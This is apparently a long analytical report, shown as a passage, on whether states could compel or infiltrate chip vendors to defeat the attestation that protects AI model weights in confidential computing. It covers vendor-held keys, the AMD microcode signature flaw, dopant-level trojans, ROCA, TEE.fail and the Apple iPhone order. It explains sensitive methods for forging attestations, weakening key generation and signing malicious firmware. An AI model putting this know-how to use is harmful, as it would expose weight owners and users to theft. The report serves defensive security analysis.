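# Government compulsion and covert subversion of hardware security vendors

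## What users of trusted hardware must believe about its maker

Trusted hardware is computer equipment that can prove to a distant user what it is running. Its processor keeps a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents should stay secret even from the computer's operator. The processor also signs a statement, called an attestation, about the software it has loaded and about its own firmware, the low-level software inside the chip. Engineers call this approach confidential computing. Intel and AMD sell processors that support it, and NVIDIA added it to its GPUs, the chips that carry out most AI computation, with the Hopper generation.

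The protection works against the operator but not against the vendor, which designs the chip and controls the keys that sign its firmware and certify its identity. A government that wanted to get past the protection could therefore turn to the vendor, as governments have done with makers of other security products. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and in 2016 the FBI obtained a court order telling Apple to write software that would weaken an iPhone's lock. Whether something similar could happen with trusted chips depends first on how much users take on the vendor's word.

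### A key released to a rented server

A company that owns an AI model may rent a server to run it. The company's main asset is the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone who copies them has the model. The server needs the weights in readable form while it computes. Methods for computing on encrypted data are still too immature for large models, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. So the company uploads encrypted weights and keeps the decryption key on its own key server until the rented machine has passed a check.

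The server's protected area creates a fresh key pair and places the public key in an attestation. The company's key server checks the attestation, encrypts the decryption key with that public key and sends it back. Only the protected area holds the private key, so nothing else can decrypt the reply. Someone who can forge an attestation can put their own public key in it and obtain the decryption key.

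This check is supposed to stop states, among other adversaries. The research institute RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for model weights that leading states might try to steal, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic repeat this advice.

*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the Greek security firm CENSUS, describes a trial of such a check on Google's cloud, with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The client sent the server a random number, so that the server could not replay an old answer. The server made a certificate for itself, and the Intel side of the machine produced a signed attestation containing the random number and a hash of the certificate (a short fingerprint that changes if the certificate changes). The client checked the signature and contents, opened an encrypted connection under the same certificate, had the server attest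 the GPU, and compared the result with its own policy. It uploaded its workload only after these checks passed, which is the point at which the company in the example would release its key. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the same pairing of Intel and NVIDIA attestations on newer chips, where the GPU withholds its session keys until the chain of attestation is validated.

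### From fused secret to certificate

The chain of trust begins in the factory. Intel burns two keys into the fuses of each processor. The Provisioning Root Key establishes the chip's identity, and the Root Seal Key protects stored data, among other uses. Each AMD processor has its own unique secret. NVIDIA burns a Device Identity Key into the GPU, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) reports that only one engine inside the GPU can read it.

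When the H100 loads its firmware, a small controller called the Foundation Security Processor starts first. The driver, which is ordinary software on the server, passes it an image of further firmware together with hashes, public keys and signatures. The controller runs the image only if NVIDIA's signature is valid, and that firmware then validates the next, larger image. A valid signature shows that somebody with the signing key approved the code, but not that the code is harmless.

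The hardware then measures what it loads, which means that it computes hashes. Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, gives AMD's rule for the customer's software in slightly simplified form:

LD := Hash(LD ‖ page ‖ metadata)

LD is the launch digest, and ‖ joins data end to end. Each memory page added to the protected area changes the digest, so the final value depends on every page and their order. A customer who knows what the server should load can compute the expected digest themselves and compare it with the final value.

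The vendor's own code is harder to check in this way. NVIDIA's attestation has room for 64 measurements, which the verifier compares with a list of approved values that NVIDIA signs and publishes. AMD's report identifies AMD's firmware by security version numbers. Intel's report contains a hash of the TDX module, the Intel code that isolates the protected area, but in 2025 CENSUS found no way to rebuild that module from source and get the same hash. CENSUS was able to do this for the Intel component that signs attestations.

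The signature on the attestation comes from an attestation key. AMD's processor computes this key from the chip's secret and the versions of its firmware:

attestation key = KDF(chip secret, boot loader version, security-processor OS version, SEV-SNP firmware version, microcode version)

A KDF, or key derivation function, is a one-way calculation that turns a secret and some other inputs into a new key. SEV-SNP is AMD's confidential-computing feature, and microcode is the firmware that controls the processor's instructions. A chip with old, flawed firmware derives a different key from a patched one, which prevents an operator from passing off the old version as the new. NVIDIA's GPU similarly mixes its fused secret with firmware measurements. Intel uses two keys. An attestation key derived from the Root Seal Key signs the attestation, and a Provisioning Certification Key derived from the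 Provisioning Root Key certifies the attestation key.

Certificates connect all this to the vendor. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the individual chip's attestation key. Intel's chain is similar but has one more link. NVIDIA's has five certificates, and the verifier replaces the root certificate with its own stored copy so that a tampered driver cannot supply a false one. The verifier also checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked. Each chain ends at a root certificate that the customer accepts without further proof.

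### Who holds the secrets, and what a customer cannot check

Intel engineers Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025) state in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, which Intel first posted in 2021, that the company stores a copy of each chip's Provisioning Root Key and uses it to derive the chip's certification key. Servers with several processors generate new shared keys on site, but they then register with Intel, which exposes the new root key to Intel's server. Intel can therefore certify an attestation key that has never been inside a chip. CENSUS points out this power and advises customers to check the measurements themselves. Doing so helps against a careless verification service but would not stop a forger who copies the expected measurements into the false attestation.

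By contrast, Intel says it removes all traces of the other fused key, the Root Seal Key, from its systems after manufacture. Outsiders cannot confirm this. Even if it is true, it does little to protect the company in the example, because Intel could certify a new attestation key without knowing the old one.

AMD probably holds each chip's secret, or something derived from it, and computes the chip's keys on demand. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) does not say so, but it does say that the company generates each chip's certificate when a customer asks for it, and that customers may request certificates for firmware versions AMD has not yet released. On the Milan and Genoa processors, the permitted version numbers allow 128 × 128 × 128 × 256 combinations, about 537 million per chip. AMD could hardly have recorded that many public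 keys for each processor at the factory.

| Secret | Exists in the chip | Vendor holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware signing keys | No | Yes |
| Root and intermediate certificate keys | No | Yes |
| Intel Provisioning Root Key and the certification key derived from it | Yes | Yes |
| Intel Root Seal Key and the attestation key derived from it | Yes | No, by Intel's assurance |
| AMD chip secret and attestation keys | Yes | Probably, in some form |
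| NVIDIA Device Identity Key | Yes | Unclear |
| Temporary keys for memory and for traffic between processor and GPU | Yes | No, though vendor-signed firmware handles them |

*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) lists assumptions behind today's trusted execution environments, including that the manufacturer knows neither the chip's root secret nor its attestation keys. This assumption is false for Intel's provisioning key, which Intel knows by design. A vendor that had erased every chip secret could still use its certificate keys to certify a chip that does not exist.

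Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains by a blockchain research organisation, names phony certificates and retained copies of keys as the most obvious holes in attestation. It then lists altered circuitry. Designers rarely publish their designs, so a customer has no blueprint to compare the chip with. The firmware is nearly as hard to inspect. When Gu and colleagues scanned the control registers of an H100 in its protected mode, 1,042 fields still returned values, and the researchers could find no public documentation of what most of those fields do.

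*Double Blind Evals*, a 2026 proposal for confidential audits of AI models, concedes that users must trust the vendor's closed firmware, but argues that this layer is the same for every user and so gives an operator no means of targeting one victim. The argument is sound for an operator acting alone, who cannot sign firmware, but it doesn't rule out targeting by the vendor, who can. The H100's driver loads firmware images from files onto the GPU at start-up, so two neighbouring machines could run different images if NVIDIA had signed both. Whether the customer would notice depends largely on reference values that NVIDIA also supplies.

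Guides for customers tend not to mention this dependence. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists seven parties to a deployment, from the model owner to the end user, and describes what each controls and what the others trust it for. The list includes the provider of the confidential-computing software but not the designer of the chips.

### Four routes to a vendor

A state can obtain a vendor's help or secrets in four ways. Under compelled assistance, the vendor helps because a legally binding order requires it. Under inducement, the state gets help without such an order, through payment, favours, threats or an appeal to patriotism. Under covert ownership, the state secretly controls the vendor. Under infiltration, the state steals secrets or places agents inside the vendor without the vendor's consent.

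| Route | Who at the vendor knows | Who can refuse | Who can go to court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compelled assistance | Lawyers, some managers and the engineers who do the work | The vendor, at the risk of penalties | The vendor, where the law allows a challenge |
| Inducement | Those who make the bargain and those who carry it out | The vendor, at a commercial or political price | Nobody has an order to contest; a vendor might sue over an unlawful threat |
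| Covert ownership | The secret owners' representatives and perhaps a few staff | Individual employees, if they find out | Outsiders, and only after exposure |
| Infiltration | The agent, or nobody | Nobody, since the state asks nobody | The vendor, once it discovers the breach |

The customer appears in only one cell of the table, the one on exposure after covert ownership, and there only as an outsider. In the example, the company that owns the weights has the most to lose, but under any of the four routes it would normally be the last to find out. Only the vendor can resist on its behalf, and the vendor's interests may differ from the company's.

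Real cases can mix the routes. An official may ask for a favour while holding an order in reserve, and a large government contract can make a request hard to decline. The distinction still matters for defence. Better security inside the vendor helps against infiltration but not against an order to its management, and a right of appeal is useless to a vendor that does not know it has been infiltrated. Pattern Labs and Anthropic include planted flaws and stolen attestation keys among their risks, and their examples of vendor-side tampering involve an attacker who alters the vendor's source code or swaps hardware on its way to a datacentre. Those are cases of infiltration, which is a different problem from a vendor that itself signs the altered code.

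### The argument in four premises

The case for worrying about vendors and governments comes down to four claims:

1. The vendor can defeat the check, by signing malicious firmware, weakening the keys in its chips or handing over keys.
2. A state can get the vendor to do so, through at least one of the four routes.
3. The act can stay secret for long enough to be useful.
4. A state would prefer this route to easier ones.

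If all four hold, the owner of the weights should not treat a valid attestation as protection against a state with power over the vendor. The first three support only the weaker conclusion that such a state could defeat that protection. Expecting it to do so requires the fourth as well.

Users must trust the manufacturer not to vouch for fake machines, though a dishonest manufacturer could not necessarily decrypt their data alone. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that nothing in the design of attestation stops a spy agency and a manufacturer from jointly producing valid attestations for a fake machine, but that this would not necessarily let them decrypt what a genuine machine is already running. In the paper's example, a state seeking a company's model weights would also need the encrypted weights and a way to put its fake server in front of the company's key server. It would probably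 need the cloud operator's help too, or a way into the operator's network. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) uses this separation in a system whose privacy claims hold if either the chipmaker or the rest of the platform fails, provided that both do not fail together.

The second premise depends partly on law, which differs between countries. The third depends on people as much as on technology, since an order that takes twenty engineers to carry out is harder to hide than a copied key. It also depends on how long the secret has to last, because a single theft of weights may take an afternoon, while a weakness built into every chip has to escape notice for years.

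The fourth premise is the easiest to overlook. A state with jurisdiction over the company in the example could order it to hand over the weights. A state without jurisdiction could attack the software around the chip. NVIDIA itself lists flawed code inside the protected area, a compromised key-server administrator and physical attack among the threats that confidential computing does not protect against. Ordinary bugs can be enough. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* cites the ÆPIC Leak, a flaw in Intel processors that let an attacker extract secrets and forge attestations using only software, without Intel's help.

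Confidential computing could make the chipmaker a more attractive target for two reasons. First, it blocks some of the easier ways to obtain users' data. The essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* lists as a benefit that a subpoena to the cloud provider cannot produce users' queries, and an investigator who cannot get them that way may well turn to the chipmaker. Second, one vendor's keys authenticate chips in a great many datacentres, so compelling or subverting that vendor could be worth more than many separate break-ins.

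As of December 2026, there is no publicly known case of a chipmaker signing malicious firmware for a government. The works that raise the possibility treat it as hypothetical. *Lessons Learned from Blockchain Applications of Trusted Execution Environments* (2022) calls it unlikely that a vendor would undermine its own products, but warns that a vendor could be compelled to disclose the identities of particular chips or cut off their service. The lack of known cases is weak evidence either way. A successful operation would leave little for the public to find, as the third premise asserts, but that does not show that one has taken place. The existing precedents are only indirect. Crypto AG sold cipher machines that had no attestation to forge, and Apple fought the 2016 order until the government withdrew it.

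## Signing malicious firmware, weakening keys and handing over keys

The first premise is that a vendor can defeat the check. There is no public case of a chipmaker doing so for a government, so the evidence comes from accidents, laboratory work and thefts. It is enough to show what a state would gain from malicious firmware, weakened keys and surrendered keys, and how easily someone might discover each.

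### Firmware with a valid signature

Microcode is a good example because it sits beneath every program on the processor, including the software in the protected area. According to *Security Analysis of x86 Processor Microcode* (Chen and Ahn, 2014), a malicious update could add instructions or change existing ones, including those that support virtual machines and encryption. The main defence is the processor's signature check.

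In September 2024 a team at Google told AMD that it could get round this check. The flaw, CVE-2024-56161, became public in February 2025. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces Google's explanation. A signature scheme first reduces the signed file to a hash, and nobody should be able to find two files with the same hash. AMD had used a function designed for another purpose, which lacks this property once somebody knows its secret key. Every affected processor used the same key, which was an example printed in a public standard. Google's researchers could therefore make public keys that the processors accepted as AMD's, and patches that shared a signature with a genuine one, which for a while gave them AMD's ability to produce patches the processors would accept.

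They used this power cautiously. Their test patch changed RDRAND, the instruction software uses to get a random number from the processor, so that it always returned 4. Solar Designer also reports that the patch cleared the flag that marks the number as valid, so correctly written software would discard the result. A hostile vendor would have no reason to include that safeguard or to choose such a conspicuous number.

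The company that rents a server to run its model could lose the model's weights if the server's random numbers are predictable. A spy who can predict the numbers used to generate the server's fresh key pair can compute the private key and decrypt the company's reply, which contains the decryption key for the weights. Linux normally mixes the processor's random numbers with randomness from other sources, but in a confidential virtual machine the host controls or can observe many of those sources, so the processor's own numbers matter more than usual.

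Loading the hostile patch required administrator control of the server, from outside the virtual machine. A state with a signed patch would have to get the same control from the cloud operator or by breaking in. AMD acknowledged that an attacker who loaded such a patch could destroy the confidentiality and integrity of a protected virtual machine.

#### Why the attestation would still look right

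AMD's attestation identifies microcode only by its version number. If AMD signed two different patches with the same number, the chip would derive the same attestation key under either, and the customer would receive the same report with the same valid certificate chain.

A malicious patch with a new version number would show up in the attestation report, but many customers would still accept it. For an earlier flaw, AMD told customers with one type of Milan processor to require a microcode version of at least 0xD1. A malicious patch numbered 0xD9 would meet that requirement. A stricter customer could accept only versions that AMD has published, which would catch a new number but not a reused one.

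A hash would expose either kind of substitution only under two conditions. First, code that the attacker has not replaced must compute the hash, because hostile firmware that measures itself can report the expected value. Second, the customer must have a reference value that the vendor cannot secretly alter for that customer alone. NVIDIA, for example, could add the hostile image to its own list of approved measurements. The customer might then notice only by comparing their values with other customers' or with a transparency log, a public record of released software.

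On the same mailing list, Bachmeyer asked whether current AMD processors can do any calculation that tampered microcode cannot disrupt. Another participant had pointed out that the processor signs the attestation and a remote party verifies it. This answers a narrower question, because AMD's separate security processor may sign an accurate statement about the version number while the main cores misbehave. The discussion did not settle whether software on those cores could detect the problem by itself.

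For a time, Linux provided an independent check on AMD's patches. After the flaw became public, Petkov, in *x86/microcode/AMD*, changed Linux to load only AMD patches whose hashes were already in its source code. A secret patch for one customer would have failed this check. But the operator of the host can switch the check off, and Petkov later dropped it for patches issued after AMD's repair, because the processor's own signature check could again detect forgeries. The signature check would still accept a secret patch that AMD had signed.

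#### What a hostile patch leaves behind

Microcode patches disappear when the processor resets, so the server must load them again at each start. An operator could remove the evidence by restarting the machine with the ordinary version. The malicious patch file might survive on a disk or in a backup, but outsiders would struggle to read it. Borrello, Easdon and colleagues note in *CustomProcessingUnit* that manufacturers keep the details of microcode confidential, which prevents independent auditing. The file would still be awkward for the vendor, because it would carry a signature that only the vendor should be able to make and would match no public release.

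Secrets also leak when many people handle them. AMD sent its fix to customers under embargo on 17 December 2024. By 21 January, five weeks later, the motherboard maker ASUS had mentioned the flaw in public release notes, where the Google researcher Tavis Ormandy spotted it. ASUS deleted the line within a day or so, but the flaw was already public. A patch for a single server need not pass through any motherboard maker, so this kind of leak is mainly a risk for firmware that a state wants on every machine.

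If a deliberate flaw were discovered, the vendor could plausibly call it a bug and issue a correction, because similar flaws occur by accident. GitHub's *GHSA-HW87-HG67-XW42* (2025) describes a separate AMD flaw in which loading a microcode patch could reduce the unpredictability of the random-number instruction RDRAND. *Breaking the Root of Trust*, published by AMD's competitor Intel, describes another 2025 case, in which a related instruction on AMD's Zen 5 processors could return predictable output without signalling a failure. There is no sign that anyone planted either flaw.

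The correction might take a long time to reach everyone. AMD did not add Zen 5 to its list of affected processors until April 2025. A year later, Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), an advisory from the makers of a popular version of Linux, still stated that a full repair required new start-up firmware from the machine's manufacturer. A repair also would not recover weights that a spy had already copied.

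### Keys with too little randomness

A vendor could leave the firmware honest and weaken the source of the keys. Suppose a chip should produce a 256-bit key, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷. Instead, it computes:

key = Hash(C ‖ s)

Here C is a long constant that only the vendor and the state know, and s is a random 40-bit number. The key is still 256 bits long, but it can take only 2⁴⁰ values, about 1.1 trillion. Someone who knows C and can make a billion guesses a second will find the key in at most about 18 minutes, and in half that time on average.

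Statistical tests would not reveal the weakness. They count ones and zeros, look for patterns and measure how often sequences recur, and the output of a good hash function passes all of these checks. A tester who doesn't know C has no practical way to tell the keys from truly random ones by examining them one at a time.

They might succeed by collecting a great many keys. When keys have only 2⁴⁰ possible values, a collection of about 1.2 million has an even chance of containing two identical keys, while true 256-bit keys would practically never repeat. A careful saboteur could defeat even this test by making C depend on the chip's serial number. Two chips with the same s would then produce different keys, and the state would still need only 1.1 trillion guesses for any chip whose serial number it knew.

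A state that weakens keys can record the traffic to a genuine machine and decrypt it months later, whereas a false attestation has to be used at the right moment. The state gains little from weakening a key that the vendor already holds, such as Intel's provisioning key, so the useful targets are keys that the chip or its software generates locally.

#### A change too small to see under an optical microscope

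Becker, Paar and colleagues showed in 2013 how somebody could build such a weakness into the silicon. Chipmakers add impurities called dopants to parts of the silicon to control how it conducts. The researchers altered the dopants in a few existing transistors so that parts of the circuit always gave the same output, without adding any components or wires. According to Becker's slides about the work (2013), the metal layers, polysilicon layer, active areas and wells all stay unchanged, which makes the alteration extremely hard to find by optical inspection. Comparison with a "golden chip", a specimen known to be good, would fail for the same reason.

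One of the team's two test designs came from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Its last stage uses AES encryption to turn an internal state into random-looking output. The team fixed most of the bits in that stage, which cut the unknown part of a 128-bit output to 32 bits, or about 4.3 billion possibilities. The output still passed the standard statistical tests because AES scrambled it so well. The generator's built-in self-test compared a short checksum with a stored value, but the team could choose the fixed bits so that the checksum still matched.

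The team worked on designs and did not tamper with a production line. Its claim of invisibility was also too strong. In 2014 Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues took apart a chip that used the same principle and distinguished the dopants with a scanning electron microscope. They reported that this takes up to sixteen times as many images as a metal layer needs. The inspection destroys the chip, so it can only be used on a sample from a batch. It also requires something to compare the images with. Flashbots observes that comparing chips with each other reveals one that differs, but not an alteration that all of them share. Smaller transistors make the imaging harder.

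A change to the circuit is difficult to target at one customer. The vendor makes chips in large batches from the same masks (the templates for each layer) and often doesn't know which customer will rent which processor. Unless the vendor makes a special batch for one big buyer, which is conceivable, the state weakens everyone's chips, including those of its own companies and agencies, and must hope that no rival discovers the constant. It cannot withdraw the change from chips already sold, although firmware might be able to switch to another source of randomness. Weakening key generation in firmware is easier to target and to reverse, but has the drawbacks of malicious firmware.

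#### Five years of bad keys from Infineon

An accident at the German chipmaker Infineon suggests how long weak keys can go unnoticed. Its smartcards and security chips generated keys for RSA, an encryption method whose safety depends on how hard it is to find the two large prime numbers behind a public key. To save time, Infineon's software picked primes of a special form:

p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

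M is a fixed product of many small primes, so only k and a are random. In a 512-bit RSA key each prime has 256 bits, but k and a together supply only about 99 bits of randomness. Matúš Nemec and colleagues, mostly at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, published this discovery in October 2017 and named it ROCA. No search through all the possible values was necessary, because the structure of the primes allowed a much faster mathematical attack. Their estimates for the worst case, at the prices of the time, were these:

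| RSA key length | Computing time on one processor core | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 2 hours | $0.06 |
| 1,024 bits | 97 days | $40–80 |
| 2,048 bits | 141 years | $20,000–40,000 |

The work divides easily among many machines, so a job that would take one core 141 years could take a large cluster a few days. The 2,048-bit keys mattered most because many organisations relied on that length, and breaking one was well within any intelligence agency's budget.

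Infineon's chips had been producing these keys since at least 2012 and had passed formal security certification. Nobody reported the flaw for about five years. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards until holders could update them. Other users had to replace keys or whole devices.

ROCA was in some ways easier to find than deliberate sabotage would be. The special form of its primes produces a pattern in the public key, and once the detection method was public, anyone could check for it in a fraction of a second with a simple program. A state would prefer a weakness that looks random to everyone else and that only it can exploit, using a secret such as the constant C above or the hidden relation between constants that made Dual_EC_DRBG suspect. ROCA was a conspicuous accident and still survived certification for five years, so a weakness of that sort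 could well last longer.

### Three kinds of surrendered key

Vendors hold several kinds of secret, and a state that asked for "the keys" would get very different powers depending on which it received.

With a **firmware signing key**, a state could write and sign its own firmware without going back to the vendor. The vendor's engineers would not know about individual operations, but the vendor would also lose all control over the targets. The state would still have to get the firmware onto a machine. The key works on every chip that accepts it, and a chip typically recognises its vendor's public key by a value fixed in the hardware. If no update can change that value, the state can keep signing firmware that those chips will accept for as long as they are in use.

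An **attestation key** belongs to one chip and lets its holder impersonate that chip. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack of the same name, which became public in October 2025. The researchers built a device for under $1,000 from second-hand equipment to watch the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. Intel's processors encrypt this memory so that the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted result. By watching for repeats, the researchers recovered the Provisioning Certification Key, which an Intel chip uses to vouch for its attestation keys. CENSUS had described the private part of this key as accessible only to Intel, but the chip also has to use it, and that use exposed it to the attack.

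The researchers then certified their own attestation keys and signed any statement they liked on computers with no protection. One forged attestation contained nonsensical measurements and still verified at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. A customer who checked the measurements would have rejected it, but a serious forger would copy the right values. The team also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a genuine GPU in a different computer as their own, while their work ran without protection. In the example of the rented server, the company would see valid attestations for the processor and GPU and release the key to its weights.

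The attack in *TEE.fail* required physical access to each machine. Intel keeps a copy of each chip's provisioning secret, so it could hand over equivalent secrets for any chip without anyone touching the machine. If the customer accepts any genuine chip, the state would need the secret for only one. Otherwise, it would need to know which chip to impersonate. Chuang and colleagues report that some users have begun to accept only listed processors in places they trust. A key stolen from a listed chip would still pass the check that the processor is on the list.

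A vendor can revoke the certificate for a single chip. When the researchers set up a bot that issued false attestations, Intel updated its revocation lists but warned that a verifier with an old copy would still accept them. Revocation worked there because the researchers had announced what they did. If a vendor secretly surrendered a key, it might be the only outsider who knew which key to revoke, and it may have promised not to. Revocation also leaves the underlying weakness in place. Intel told the researchers that no microcode update can change the memory encryption of current processors. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it does not plan a remedy because it considers physical attacks outside what its product should resist.

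A **certificate-authority key**, meaning a vendor's root or intermediate key, is more powerful still. It lets the state certify any number of nonexistent chips, each with a new identity. The state could use a different fake chip for each victim and discard it afterwards. A victim might keep a copy of the certificate but could not tell it was false, because only the vendor can check it against the record of chips actually made. To undo the damage, the vendor would have to replace the key and issue new certificates for all the genuine chips under it. If the root key leaked, every verifier would also have to replace its stored copy.

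Some vendors also use secrets that whole families of chips share. Intel encrypts the fused keys in its processors with a Global Wrapping Key, which is the same in all chips of one design. Intel (2026) reported that a researcher claimed to have extracted this key from Gemini Lake, a family of low-power processors, and said that the confidential virtual machines on its servers were not affected. Unmitigated Risk, a blog on security engineering, points out that microcode updates cannot change fuses. A state that obtained such a key for a server processor could therefore use it for the life of the design, though it would still need to read the encrypted secrets out of each chip.

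### Theft and interception without the vendor's consent

An intelligence agency can copy keys without involving the vendor's management. In February 2015 The Intercept published documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor of the US National Security Agency (NSA), about an operation against Gemalto, then the largest maker of SIM cards. Each SIM contains a secret key, which Gemalto generated and also sent to the phone company. According to the documents, the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, searched employees' emails in 2010 to find out how the keys were sent, and then collected them in bulk. With a SIM's key, an agency can decrypt recorded calls, at least on older 2G networks, without asking the phone company or touching the phone.

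Gemalto replied within a week that the two agencies had probably attacked it in 2010 and 2011. It said they had reached only its office networks and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale, partly because it had already introduced a safer way of sending them. The number of keys the agencies obtained is still disputed. The keys were vulnerable because a second copy existed and had to be sent. Intel's provisioning secrets also exist in a second copy, but according to CENSUS the company keeps them in a hardware security module, a device built to use keys without revealing them.

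Agencies have also tampered with equipment in transit. A 2010 NSA document, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, describes how NSA staff intercepted servers and routers being shipped to targets abroad, installed implants, repacked the equipment and sent it on. A photograph showed staff opening a Cisco box. Cisco said it had not known about the interceptions, and its chief executive complained to President Obama. The company later shipped some equipment to decoy addresses to make interception harder.

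Intercepting a shipment lets an agency single out a target, because the parcel bears the target's name, but it leaves a physical object for the target to find. Trusted chips would make interception harder because the agency could not load its own firmware without the vendor's signature, though it could still attach a device like the one in *TEE.fail*. With a surrendered signing key, the agency could sign malicious firmware so that the chip accepts it, then install it on the intercepted hardware.

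### How the acts compare

A state that wanted to steal weights once would probably do best with a signed patch or a false certificate, because it could target one company with either and stop once it had the weights. Weak key generation is better suited to collecting data from many users over years. All three methods also need something else, such as access to the server or its network traffic. With that access, the vendor can defeat the attestation check, so a valid attestation alone cannot rule out that it has done so.

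| Act | What the state gains | Can it single out one customer? | How long it lasts | What trace it leaves | Can the vendor undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing malicious firmware | Control of what the chip does, including its random numbers | Yes, with access to the customer's server | Until the machine loads clean firmware | A signed file, and perhaps an unfamiliar version or hash | Yes, but stolen data stays stolen |
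| Weakening key generation in the circuit | The ability to guess keys and decrypt recorded traffic | Hardly, except through a special batch | The life of the chip | A physical change that is costly to find; perhaps repeated keys | Only by replacing chips, or if firmware can use another source |
| Handing over a firmware signing key | Power to sign any firmware for a whole range of chips | Yes, at each use | Often the life of the chips | None from the copying; a signed file at each use | Often not on chips already sold |
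| Handing over one chip's attestation key | Power to impersonate that chip | Yes | Until revocation, or until customers require firmware that changes the key | None from the copying; false attestations that look genuine | Yes, if verifiers refresh their lists |
| Handing over a certificate-authority key | Power to invent any number of chips | Yes, at each use | Until verifiers stop trusting the key | Certificates that only the vendor can recognise as false | Yes, by replacing certificates on a large scale |

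## Court orders to write and sign software in the United States

The second premise is that a state can get a vendor to use its power over the chip. In the United States, the most straightforward way to try is to seek an order from an ordinary court in a criminal case. The closest precedent is from February 2016, when a judge ordered Apple to write and sign software for a single iPhone. The government dropped the case six weeks later, before the judge had ruled on Apple's objections, so we have to infer the law from older cases, a contrary ruling in Brooklyn and a few disputes over keys.

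### A law from 1789 and a gambling investigation

Prosecutors who want a court to order a company to write and sign software rely on the All Writs Act, which the first US Congress passed in 1789. A writ is a written court order. The Lowell Milken Institute's *28 U.S. Code § 1651* (2016) gives the current text, which lets federal courts issue "all writs necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions", provided they are "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". A court can use the Act only to carry out something it already has power to do, such as a search under a warrant, and a warrant requires probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. An agency could not use the Act to get an innocent company's model weights simply because it wanted them. Foreign-intelligence orders follow different rules.

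The leading case is *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977). The FBI was investigating illegal gambling at an address on East 14th Street in New York. A judge allowed the FBI to attach pen registers, which record the numbers dialled, to two telephones and ordered the telephone company to help. The company told the FBI which wires to use but refused to lease it the spare lines needed to install the devices somewhere inconspicuous. Agents spent four days looking for a place to run their own cable without alerting the suspects, and found none.

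The Supreme Court upheld the order. In its opinion, available on FindLaw, the Court weighed three factors that later courts have treated as a test. The first was how close the company was to the case. The suspects were using its lines, and it was a regulated utility with a duty to serve the public. The second was the burden on the company. It used pen registers itself, the FBI would pay, and the Court called the required help "meager". The third was necessity, since the FBI had no other conceivable way to carry out the surveillance.

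The Court added that judges may not impose unreasonable burdens on third parties. It also found support in the actions of Congress, which had approved of pen registers and in 1970 had told courts to order telephone companies to help with wiretaps. There is no known similar statute about writing software that weakens a product.

### The order to Apple

On 2 December 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife shot and killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone 5C that Farook's employer, the county, had issued to him. The FBI had a warrant and the county's consent to search the phone but not the passcode, and the phone could erase its data after ten wrong guesses. The U.S. Department of Justice (2016) told the court in its application that Apple had the "exclusive technical means" to help and had declined to do so voluntarily. Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym signed the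 order on 16 February 2016, the day the government applied, without first hearing from Apple.

The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) required Apple's help to achieve three things:

1. The phone would not erase its data after too many wrong guesses.
2. The FBI could submit guesses electronically instead of typing them on the screen.
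3. The phone's software would add no delay between guesses.

A computer could then try every passcode in turn. A four-digit code has only 10,000 possibilities.

The order suggested that Apple provide a signed software file. The file would run from the phone's temporary memory, leave the installed operating system unchanged and contain the phone's unique identifier, so that it would work only on that phone. Apple could keep the phone on its own premises and let the FBI send passcode guesses remotely. Apple had to tell the government its reasonable costs and had five business days to object.

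The FBI could not do this alone because an iPhone only runs system software signed by Apple. When a phone installs an operating system, Apple's server adds that phone's identifier to the authorisation and then signs it. If somebody changes the code or the identifier, the signature no longer matches and the phone will not install the file. Trusted chips check their firmware in a similar way, so the iPhone dispute also matters to people who use those chips.

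### What Apple objected to

*Apple asks judge to vacate order on locked iPhone* (Tucker and Abdollah, 2016) reported on 25 February that Apple had asked the judge to cancel the order. Apple estimated that the software would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, though this labour was never its main complaint. Prosecutors answered in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016) that a company with more than 100,000 employees could spare them, and offered to pay.

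#### Whether Congress had withheld the power

Apple argued that the court lacked authority because Congress had refused to grant it. It relied on the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), which requires telephone carriers to build networks on which police with a court order can intercept calls. But CALEA does not authorize law-enforcement agencies to dictate the design of equipment or services, and it exempts "information services", which include electronic messaging. A carrier also need not decrypt a customer's communications unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt them.

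Apple (2016) argued in its reply brief that Congress could not have spared carriers this work while leaving courts free to impose it on companies that CALEA exempts. Apple quoted Louis Freeh, the FBI director in 1994, who assured a senator that if communications arrived encrypted, "that is my problem". The Obama administration had considered asking Congress to extend CALEA but decided against it.

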